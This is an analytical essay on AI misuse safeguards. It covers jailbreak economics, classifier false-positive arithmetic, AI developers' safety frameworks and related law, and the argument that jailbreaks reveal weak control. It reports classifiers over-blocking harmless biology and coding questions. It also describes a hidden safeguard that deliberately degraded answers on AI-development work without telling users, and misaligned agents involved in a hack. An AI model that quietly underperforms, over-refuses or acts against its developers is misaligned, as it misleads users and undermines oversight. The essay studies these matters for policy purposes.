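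Adversarial training can't correct every mistake, because people can phrase a request in more ways than any set of examples could cover. Researchers were working on this problem long before ChatGPT, first with systems that recognise images. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, a leading researcher on the subject, said the field "got nowhere" in ten years, despite producing more than 9,000 papers.

Layering safeguards helps, but less than multiplying their failure rates would imply. ARI calculates that if each of five layers blocks 90% of attacks, only 0.001% will get past all five. This assumes that the layers fail independently. If all five were trained on similar examples, an unusual request that gets past one may well get past the others. In the worst case, where every layer misses the same requests, five layers let through 10% of attacks, as many as one layer would. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to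 refuse biological misuse separately from training its classifiers, so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to miss the same requests.

Making jailbreaks harder can still be worthwhile, because most attackers are easily discouraged. Someone who wants to amuse his friends may give up after ten minutes, and a jailbreak that takes seven hours would deter nearly everyone who is merely curious.

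Raising the time an expert needs for a universal jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours won't deter a criminal gang or a government. If the expert charges $100 an hour, the price rises from about $17 to $700, which the hackers of 2025 could easily have afforded. Against such people, resistance helps mainly if they have to keep paying.

OpenAI thinks they often will. Serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that an attacker's effort would rise exponentially if he needed a separate jailbreak for each one, so it worries less about narrow jailbreaks than universal ones. If a task takes 50 exchanges and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards on each, he would complete all 50 without being blocked about once in 200 tries.

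But the effort rises that steeply only if each block forces him to start again. If he can simply repeat the exchange that failed, he needs about 56 exchanges instead of 50, which is hardly an obstacle. How much resistance the safeguards provide therefore depends on what happens after a block, especially whether repeated blocks lead the developer to review the account.

How much resistance a defence provides also depends on how many people can use the same jailbreak. If 1,000 people use a universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the work averages about 25 seconds per person. If the developer blocks it after one person has used it, that person has spent the full seven hours and has to start looking for another.

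## Pricing the cost to everyone else

A safety classifier has to check every request, because no one knows in advance which users are attackers. Most of its mistakes affect people who have done nothing wrong, and the rarer attackers are, the more of these people it blocks for each attacker it stops.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious. A classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. An error rate of 0.1% sounds excellent, but 0.1% of 999,990 is about 1,000, so the classifier blocks about 1,000 innocent requests in order to stop 9 harmful ones. Fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are malicious. The general formula is:

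harmless requests blocked per harmful one caught = (harmless requests × false-positive rate) ÷ (harmful requests × catch rate)

| Malicious requests per million | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,111 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 1.1 |
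| 10 | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 11 |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,010 |

The first three rows best support the argument from small numbers. The classifier blocks about 1,000 harmless requests whether a million requests include one malicious request or a thousand, so its benefit shrinks as malicious requests become rarer, while the harm to other users stays the same.

In the last row, the developer has tightened the classifier to catch nearly every harmful request. Compared with the first row, it blocks 9,000 more harmless requests and catches 0.9 more harmful ones, which is 10,000 extra blocks for each extra catch. The average is only 1,010 blocks per catch, so a developer should judge each tightening by what it adds rather than by the average.

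Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong block inconveniences the user and how much harm blocking a real jailbreak prevents. If each wrong block wastes two minutes of a user's time, 111 of them waste a little under four hours. That is too much of other people's time to waste to stop a chatbot from insulting someone who asked to be insulted.

The result is different for help with a weapon. In the earlier invented example, each would-be attacker had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths. Suppose a block prevents only 1% of that harm, because most attackers try again or switch to an open-weight model. Blocking one attacker still saves one expected life, while other people lose four hours. Even if the chatbot made 10,000 blocks for each attacker it caught, other people would lose about 333 hours, or two months of one person's working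 time.

But two minutes is far too low for some users. A hospital's security team may need an answer during an attack, and a block may hold up medical research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Blocking people like these may lead to deaths, as may a successful jailbreak. A developer therefore needs to know which users its classifier blocks, as well as how many.

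### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests. If each session had 50 requests and blocks fell at random, a block rate of 0.1% per request would interrupt about 5% of sessions.

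Some users were blocked far more often than others, though. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, so a biology student would have met blocks constantly, while someone drafting contracts might never have seen one. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test of the early safeguards, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model, and the safeguards blocked 43. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 in virology. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. This was a small test of one configuration, but chance is an unlikely explanation for blocking all 15 biology questions.

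Anthropic had chosen this by giving Fable 5 a very wide safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes near any line between safe and risky requests, so Anthropic drew the line well towards the harmless end. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic says it blocked a large fraction of the hacking-related requests it considered low-risk, such as requests to look for software flaws that other tools could already find. Even debugging and reading server logs could trigger a block.

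The margin also means that a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only requests that Anthropic would have allowed if it could have identified them reliably. Anthropic put the jailbreak that prompted the US government's June order in this category. It still trained a new classifier to block this narrow jailbreak. The new classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affected every programmer who used Fable 5.

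When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a fallback sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead, and the user received a notice. In the exam test, Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions when the testers asked it directly, so a student whose question went there would usually have lost little. But the testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where the fallback did not work and a blocked question produced only an error message. They warned that one such error could halt a larger job involving several AI agents.

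Anthropic defends the wide margin by saying it would otherwise have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. This is a fairly good defence, because biologists could still use the older model and were hardly worse off than under a delay where that fallback worked, while everyone else got the new model sooner. The defence weakens the longer the wide margin stays in place.

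### What the reductions leave out

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results or study for a biology course. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

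In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the changes as an answer to a major complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of interruptions from false positives. Losing customers costs Anthropic revenue, and it may also reduce safety if they move to a model with weaker safeguards.

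In August the 85% referred to all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. In September Anthropic used the same figure more narrowly, for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The 60% referred both to a fall in false positives and to a fall in interventions per session for Claude Code users, which need not be the same. Part of that fall came from a rule change that now lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. A developer that permits something it used to block will record fewer blocks even if its classifier is no better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones.

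Anthropic's most important omission is the number of harmful biology requests missed before and after the change. A developer can reduce false positives by loosening the classifier's threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which need not. If the old biology classifier missed 2 harmful requests in 100 and the new one missed 6, three times as many would get through, but the 85% figure would be the same. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at making fine distinctions and that it checked that harmful and dual-use research requests would still "generally trigger" it.

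The evidence on hacking is much better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new classifiers flagged every example in a test set of harmful requests. Anthropic also tested both versions with an automated attacker, which could call the model up to 400 times per task, and found them about equally robust. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. Its testers obtained a working exploit in four sessions, but only when a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

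This makes a large increase in dangerous help with hacking unlikely, though it can't rule out a small one. Anthropic also now deliberately allows some requests that an attacker would value, such as searches for flaws in source code. It thinks these searches favour defenders, who have the code, whereas attackers more often have only the finished program. That is true of a bank's private software, but anyone can read an open-source project's code. Fable 5.1 still won't write an exploit for the flaws it finds, and it still interrupts people more often than Opus 5 does.

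### Stored conversations and extra computing

Some safeguards burden even users whom no classifier flags. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all business customers' traffic with its most capable models for 30 days. It said the stored conversations would help it detect attacks that are spread over many requests and look harmless one at a time, and help staff find false positives. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

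The data retention rule affected every request, whereas a false-positive rate of 0.1% affects one in a thousand. Companies whose contracts or regulators forbid suppliers to keep their data faced a serious obstacle, however well they behaved. Anthropic relaxed the rule less than three months later, after pressure from business customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that OpenAI had just announced a way to monitor its frontier models for misuse without retaining what customers wrote.

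CX Today's headline is slightly overstated. Under the policy set out in Anthropic's *Covered Models* as of November 2026, the default minimum retention period is still 30 days, including for the new Fable 5.2. Eligible businesses can have their data deleted at once under a temporary arrangement. They are then meant to move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on data that the customer stores in its own cloud. By default, the customer's staff do any human review, not Anthropic's. That should work well when a rogue employee or a thief misuses a company's account, but presumably less well when the company itself is the attacker.

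Screening for jailbreaks takes less computing than it used to, since Anthropic's newer classifiers give most traffic only a light first check. This saves a lot because almost all traffic is harmless, so a thorough check of every request is mostly wasted effort. If the thorough check added 20% to the computing a request uses but only one request in 20 needed it, the average increase would be 1%, plus whatever the first check uses.

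Staff time is harder to reduce. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. A small company can't do that, so it has a good reason to build on a model whose developer has already done so.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave users no notice when it took effect. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page document. When the system detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 still answered but deliberately gave less effective help. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million.

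AI researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the purpose as well as the secrecy, because Anthropic could use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. By the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologised, said it had made the wrong trade-off, and decided to make the safeguard visible.

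One argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible block lets an attacker see that his attempt failed, so he can change something and try again, as Anthropic's automated attacker does. If he gets a poor answer with no notice, he may not realise that anything has stopped him. The jailbreak tax likewise hurts most when the attacker can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Innocent users also can't tell when a hidden safeguard has weakened the model's answers. A student might spend a week on code that the model had weakened on purpose, or conclude that a promising method doesn't work. Because he doesn't know about the safeguard, he won't switch to another model or complain, so the developer loses one of its best ways to learn about false positives. When attackers are rare, most of the people a hidden safeguard misleads may well be innocent. Once people find out about it, the damage also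 spreads well beyond 0.03% of traffic, since anyone doing similar work then has reason to doubt every disappointing answer.

Making the safeguard visible also had a drawback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It didn't explain why, but a safeguard that attackers can probe may well need a wider safety margin.

For most chatbots, telling users when a weaker model has answered them is better than hiding it. The developer can keep part of the benefit of secrecy by not saying exactly what triggered the switch. The notice gives attackers some information, but it avoids deceiving honest users about what they are getting.

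### Making mistakes rarer or cheaper

With narrower rules, a safeguard blocks fewer harmless requests. Fallback and partial answers don't change the number of blocks much, but they reduce how much help a user loses with each one.

Fallback works best for people who don't need the strongest model. It does little for a scientist who chose Fable 5 for its skill in biology, and Anthropic concedes that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Narrower rules can't fully solve this, because the scientist's request may be word for word what an attacker would write. These users need some form of verified access. The fallback model must also be weak enough in the subject being restricted. Fable 5.1 passes biology requests to Opus 5 but hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with this fallback performed nearly the same as Opus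 4.8 on hacking tasks.

OpenAI introduced a form of partial answer it calls safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. A model with ordinary refusal training has to guess which, then answer fully or not at all. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 for the same information of this kind in two wordings. It gave full technical details to one and refused the other.

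Safe completion judges the answer instead of the person. During training, one automatic grader scores how well each answer keeps to OpenAI's safety rules and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The model gets the most reward by helping as far as the rules allow, because a dangerous answer gets none and a bare refusal gets little. When asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the specifications but pointed to the safety standards and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

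Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained for safe completion, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other model's on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more than a point more helpful, on a four-point scale, on prompts that the grader had classed as malicious. The extra help on those prompts consisted of warnings, safe alternatives and permitted information, and the grader tended to class doubtful prompts as malicious. Human reviewers judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model in 30%, and gave the two similar safety ratings.

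The mistakes were also milder. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion can't explain the whole gap. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did worse in one respect, giving slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about crime, though the consequences were probably less serious.

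These are OpenAI's own tests, and they drew on ordinary use of ChatGPT, so they don't show how well safe completion resists a determined jailbreaker. Someone could also try to combine several partial answers into a complete one. A licensed pyrotechnician still doesn't get the figures he asked for. Partial answers suit subjects where the general explanation is useful and only the details are dangerous, which excludes sexual images of children, where no part of the output is acceptable.

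A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's model usually can't retrain it in this way, but it can write standing instructions for it. Anthropic's system card reports how the model handles harmful and harmless requests with and without such instructions, measured without the surrounding classifiers. With no instructions, Fable 5.1 gave an undesirable answer to 5.33% of harmful requests and refused no harmless ones on sensitive subjects. In Claude's consumer app, where it runs with safety instructions, it gave an undesirable answer to 0.47% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. If one in 100 sensitive requests were harmful, the instructions would cause about seven refusals of harmless requests for each bad answer they prevented. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of the bad ones discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Seven refusals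 may be too many to prevent an answer like that, but could easily be justified if they prevented real help with violence.

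## Setting a target for each kind of harm

To decide how much resistance to build against a particular harm, a developer can multiply four estimates:

expected harm = people who try × chance of success at the effort they will spend × uplift × damage

Success means that an attacker gets past the safeguards before giving up, and uplift is how much that success raises the chance that they cause the harm. Stronger safeguards mainly reduce the chance of success, and they are worth having if the harm they prevent outweighs the burden on everyone else, which comes mostly from false positives.

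### Three cases with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users who send it 10 billion requests a year. Half of the people who try to jailbreak it succeed, and the developer is considering stronger safeguards that would let only a tenth succeed. Each harmless request that the new safeguards block would waste two minutes of the user's time, worth $1 at $30 an hour. These numbers and those below are invented.

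Suppose 100,000 users a year, 1% of the total, try to make the chatbot insult them. We can generously assume that they couldn't get insulted anywhere else and that each insult does $1 of damage. The stronger safeguards prevent 40,000 insults, or $40,000 of damage. But a filter this strict also blocks a million harmless requests, 0.01% of all requests, which costs $1 million at $1 each. The filter isn't worth using here because so few users seek insults. It would pay for itself only if 2.5 million people, a quarter of all users, did.

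Suppose 10,000 users a year try to make a sexual image of a real person, and a fifth of those who succeed would not have made one with another tool. With basic safeguards, the chatbot adds 1,000 victims a year, and with stronger ones it adds 200. If we value the harm to each victim at $10,000, preventing those 800 cases is worth $8 million. The stronger safeguards also block 0.2% of users' one billion harmless image requests, at a cost of $2 million.

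In the third case, ten people a year, or one user in a million, want help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak raises each person's chance of carrying out an attack by 1 in 10,000, but an attack would kill 100,000 people. If we value each life at $10 million, roughly as US regulators do, an attack would do $1 trillion of damage. The stronger safeguards prevent 40 expected deaths a year, worth $400 million. They block 0.1% of all requests, which costs $10 million. We can double that to $20 million because some of the blocked users are scientists who lose far more than two minutes.

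| Harm | People who try | Uplift | Damage per case | Harm prevented | Cost to other users | Harm prevented ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting text | 100,000 | 100% | $1 | $40,000 | $1 million | 0.04 |
| Sexual image of a real person | 10,000 | 20% | $10,000 | $8 million | $2 million | 4 |
| Help with a biological weapon | 10 | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $400 million | $20 million | 20 |

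The third case has one ten-thousandth as many attackers as the first, and a successful jailbreak almost never leads to an attack. The safeguards still prevent 10,000 times as much harm as in the first case, because each attack would do so much damage.

### When an input is wrong by a factor of ten

A tenfold error in one of the numbers wouldn't change either conclusion. It could raise the ratio for insults from 0.04 to 0.4, which still wouldn't justify the filter, or lower the ratio for the biological weapon from 20 to 2, which would still justify the safeguards. Two such errors in the same direction would reverse either conclusion.

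The ratio for sexual images could be anywhere from 0.4 to 40, and a single error is enough to reverse the answer. Better estimates would therefore help most in this case. The damage figure is the least reliable, because an image that stays on one phone does much less harm than one that a whole school has seen.

Uncertainty about a rare catastrophe also tends to raise the expected harm. Suppose the developer thinks the uplift for the biological weapon is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,700, nearly four times the middle guess, because the highest estimate raises the average far more than the lowest reduces it. A developer that uses only its middle guess will therefore underestimate the risk.

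Uplift can also fall tenfold within months once open-weight models catch up, so the developer has to redo the calculation regularly.

### The objection that the numbers are guesswork

A calculation like this can make a guess look like a measurement, because nobody knows how many people want to build a biological weapon. A developer that wants to launch its model can also choose inputs that favour launching.

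A developer can't avoid guessing how large the expected harm is. If it leaves its biology safeguards weak, it is acting as though the harm is small, even if it never writes down a number. It can also calculate how large the risk would have to be to justify stronger safeguards. Given the costs and damage above, they are worthwhile if a model that anyone could jailbreak would add more than 1 in 20,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. Experts may well agree on whether the increase is above that threshold, even if they disagree on its exact size.

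A developer that counts unlikely deaths from an attack also has to count unlikely deaths from research that its safeguards delay. Otherwise, a large enough disaster can seem to justify any precaution, and a developer could block every biology question by assuming a billion deaths. The safeguards in the third case save 40 expected lives a year, so they would do more harm than good if they delayed medical research that would have saved 50.

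Some people will also object to weighing a woman's humiliation against other users' convenience at all, since she gets nothing from the chatbot. A developer can respect this objection by banning some outputs whatever the calculation shows, as most already do with sexual images of children. The developer still has to decide how much effort to put into enforcing the ban.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

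An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they persist, which a single percentage doesn't show. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could account for this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer has a chatbot that could help a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold.

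The estimate takes five steps.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the chatbot to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for useless, to 1, for as helpful as the unguarded model's, and records how many requests each tester fulfils as the hours go by.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts during the exercise, but each time they would have lost one, the developer adds the time that a separate team needed to get round a ban.
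4. Experts estimate how long novices would keep trying, and how their chance of causing the harm grows with time, both without the chatbot and with an unguarded version.
5. The developer adds the time spent on jailbreaking to the second of these curves and calculates the risk.

The formula for the risk is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage if one succeeds, *f(t)* is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries. The developer subtracts the risk with no chatbot from the risk with the guarded chatbot.

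Safeguards affect the calculation through *p(t)*. Suppose an unguarded chatbot gives a novice a 10% chance of success after 30 days of work. If 40 out of 100 novices would work that long, the expected number of successes is four. If jailbreaking adds 60 days and only five novices would work for 90, the expected number falls to 0.5. If the expected number without a chatbot is 0.2, the guarded chatbot adds 0.3.

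By this measure, the seven hours that AISI's expert needed to jailbreak a well-defended model look less impressive. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, and seven hours is less than a tenth of two working weeks. If a universal jailbreak keeps working, the time needed to find it would hardly deter someone who had planned to spend two weeks.

A published jailbreak could suddenly make the estimate out of date, so the hypothetical developer keeps testing after launch and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to use the answers.

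This wouldn't work for sexual images, where one request can do the damage before anyone responds. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests, and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The example also covers only novices, so it doesn't apply to state-sponsored hackers.

They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right, because a written safety case at least lets outsiders see whether the conclusion depends on the red team's hours, which were measured, or on the number of days a terrorist would persist, which is a guess. They also warn that a developer that is too cautious about every input will raise false alarms.

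### What developers promise

The four developers compared here mostly set their targets by describing an attacker and promising that the model won't help him much. None of them states a target as an amount of expected harm or as the number of hours a jailbreak should take.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to a target for jailbreak resistance. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong case that their safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, it recommends a higher standard, under which even a team of recent PhDs with millions of dollars would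 be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

Anthropic says it expects to meet the lower standard continuously but cannot guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It promises less for the higher standard, and its own plan there is to extend its existing protections to more uses. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, arguing that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace.

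OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry or hacking. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI can meet the standard by showing that users can't jailbreak the model, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It suggests measuring resistance by red-teamers' success relative to the resources they use. That is the right thing to measure, but OpenAI doesn't set a passing score.

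AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague". The critique also rates the stakes of misuse as relatively low for models that a developer can withdraw, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happens. That is plausible for hacking, where criminals usually start with small targets, but less reassuring for biology, where the first successful attack could be a large one.

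OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Attackers today have much better alternatives, so this baseline overstates what a jailbreak adds now, but it also stops the threshold from rising every time someone carelessly releases a model. A separate clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

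Developers can revise these promises when a model nears a threshold. The 2025 framework told OpenAI to halt development of any model with "Critical" hacking ability until the company had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that Astra might have reached that level. The company temporarily slowed its training, tightened security and said it would revise the framework. In September OpenAI confirmed the rating and announced stronger safeguards for the release. Anyone judging a developer against its framework should therefore check which version applied at the time.

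The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. A model that reaches one needs a safety case, which a company committee must find adequate before general release. The framework doesn't specify how hard the model must be to jailbreak.

Only xAI sets a numerical target. Under its August 2025 framework, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons. This target is easy to check, but the result depends on which requests xAI includes in the test, and someone who can rephrase a request 20 times may still get through.

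| Developer | Harms with a written target for misuse | How the developer states it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards that named kinds of attacker can't reliably get past |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently" minimised |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, hacking, manipulation | A safety case that a committee finds adequate |
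| xAI | Restricted requests, such as help with weapons | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered |

None of these frameworks sets a target for insults or for sexual images of real people. Developers cover those harms in their usage policies, which list what users may not do but seldom specify how hard it should be to do it. Leaving out insults is consistent with the calculation above. Leaving out sexual images is harder to defend, because they can be worth resisting even on modest assumptions. xAI already had its 1-in-20 target when Grok posted large numbers of sexualised pictures on X, but the target didn't cover them.

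OpenAI left persuasion out of its *Preparedness Framework* because persuasion doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations, lists harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no levels for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring for manipulation after release will probably work better than testing beforehand.

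### What the law requires

Western laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to write targets and keep to them, but don't specify how much resistance is enough. This is partly because legislators built on what companies were already doing. GovAI says company frameworks like Anthropic's provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. OpenAI's governance framework uses the law's definition, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The company's own *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher threshold of thousands of deaths, so a plot that could kill 200 people might meet the legal standard but not the voluntary one.

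The fine can reach $1 million per violation, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a business that advises companies on AI. The law requires developers to follow what they publish, which gives them a reason to publish little that anyone could check. A company that promised that no expert could jailbreak its model in under 100 hours would break its promise if an expert did it in 99, but it is much harder to prove that a company failed to minimise a risk "sufficiently".

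From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California, New York sets no minimum level of jailbreak resistance.

The EU goes a little further. Developers can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. They must also make their safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Signatories decide what counts as robust enough, though the EU's AI Office can question their reasoning.

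China's security standard for generative AI, first published in 2024 and later turned into a national standard, sets numerical targets for refusals. Providers must keep at least 500 test questions that a chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. They test the chatbot on a random sample of at least 300 questions from each set. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions to refuse include political content, such as incitement to subvert the state, as well as violence, pornography and discrimination.

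The Chinese standard rightly limits both how often a chatbot answers forbidden questions and how often it refuses acceptable ones. Without the second limit, a provider could pass by refusing everything. But a chatbot can pass while answering 15 of 300 forbidden questions, and the standard requires the same 95% refusal rate for discriminatory remarks as for incitement to violence. Providers also prepare their own questions, and a chatbot that refuses them when asked plainly may still answer after an hour of persistent effort. The percentages are therefore a reasonable minimum for ordinary use but a poor target for resisting jailbreaks.

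### The argument that does not count misuse

Some people who worried about advanced AI drew a different lesson from the first ChatGPT jailbreaks in December 2022. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make its product follow simple rules, and it had failed. If it used the same methods on a far more capable system, following the rules might matter much more.

On this view, the number of people who attempt jailbreaks doesn't matter, because a jailbreak is evidence about how well the developer controls the model. The expected-harm formula leaves this evidence out. If the only person who ever broke the rules were a harmless hobbyist, the formula would give an expected harm of almost zero, even though his jailbreak showed that the rules don't hold.

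The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, makes a later version of the argument in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that current training methods depend on people supervising the AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

One answer is that a jailbreak shows what a model does when someone works hard to make it misbehave, which is weak evidence of what it does the rest of the time. A bank clerk who falls for a skilled fraudster isn't necessarily a thief. Narayanan and colleagues go further and doubt that a rogue AI would ever be more capable than people using AI to do harm. They expect well-resourced malicious users to become a danger long before any rogue system does. They think training a model to behave can't stop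 those users, so they consider it moot whether such training could stop a rogue AI.

The last step doesn't follow, because society might defend itself against malicious users in other ways, such as by fixing vulnerable software, and still need its AI systems to behave when nobody is attacking them. The danger has also become less hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI's systems were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks afterwards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the hack as the kind of incident that better training is meant to prevent, and places it amid several security incidents caused by misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that act against their developers' intentions. Narayanan and colleagues had allowed for something like this in 2023, when they wrote that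 comparing safeguards with social media moderation might stop being appropriate once AI systems had more autonomy.

Another answer is that developers could make their models much harder to jailbreak but choose not to, because the models would also become less useful. Anthropic's prototype classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Some jailbreaks therefore succeed because developers chose to refuse fewer harmless requests. This weakens the claim that developers have no control but doesn't refute it, because the prototype put filters around the model without making the model itself better at keeping to rules.

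Adding a classifier that catches more jailbreaks doesn't make the model itself follow rules more reliably. A developer worried about reliability would do better to test the model on long tasks with the classifiers switched off and count how often it breaks a rule without being asked to. A company that builds a customer service chatbot on someone else's model can do little about reliability except choose its supplier carefully, so this worry gives it no reason to spend more on stopping its few jailbreakers.

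## Catching what gets through

If a developer settles for less than perfect resistance, some users will get past the safeguards. Someone may still stop them before they do any harm, which adds a term to the estimate of expected harm:

remaining harm = expected harm × (1 − chance that someone stops the attacker in time)

Stopping half of the attackers after they jailbreak the chatbot is therefore worth as much as halving the number who succeed in jailbreaking it, and a developer can choose whichever costs less. The person who stops an attacker could also be someone outside the company, such as a police officer or a supplier who turns down a suspicious order.

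### The case for defences outside the model

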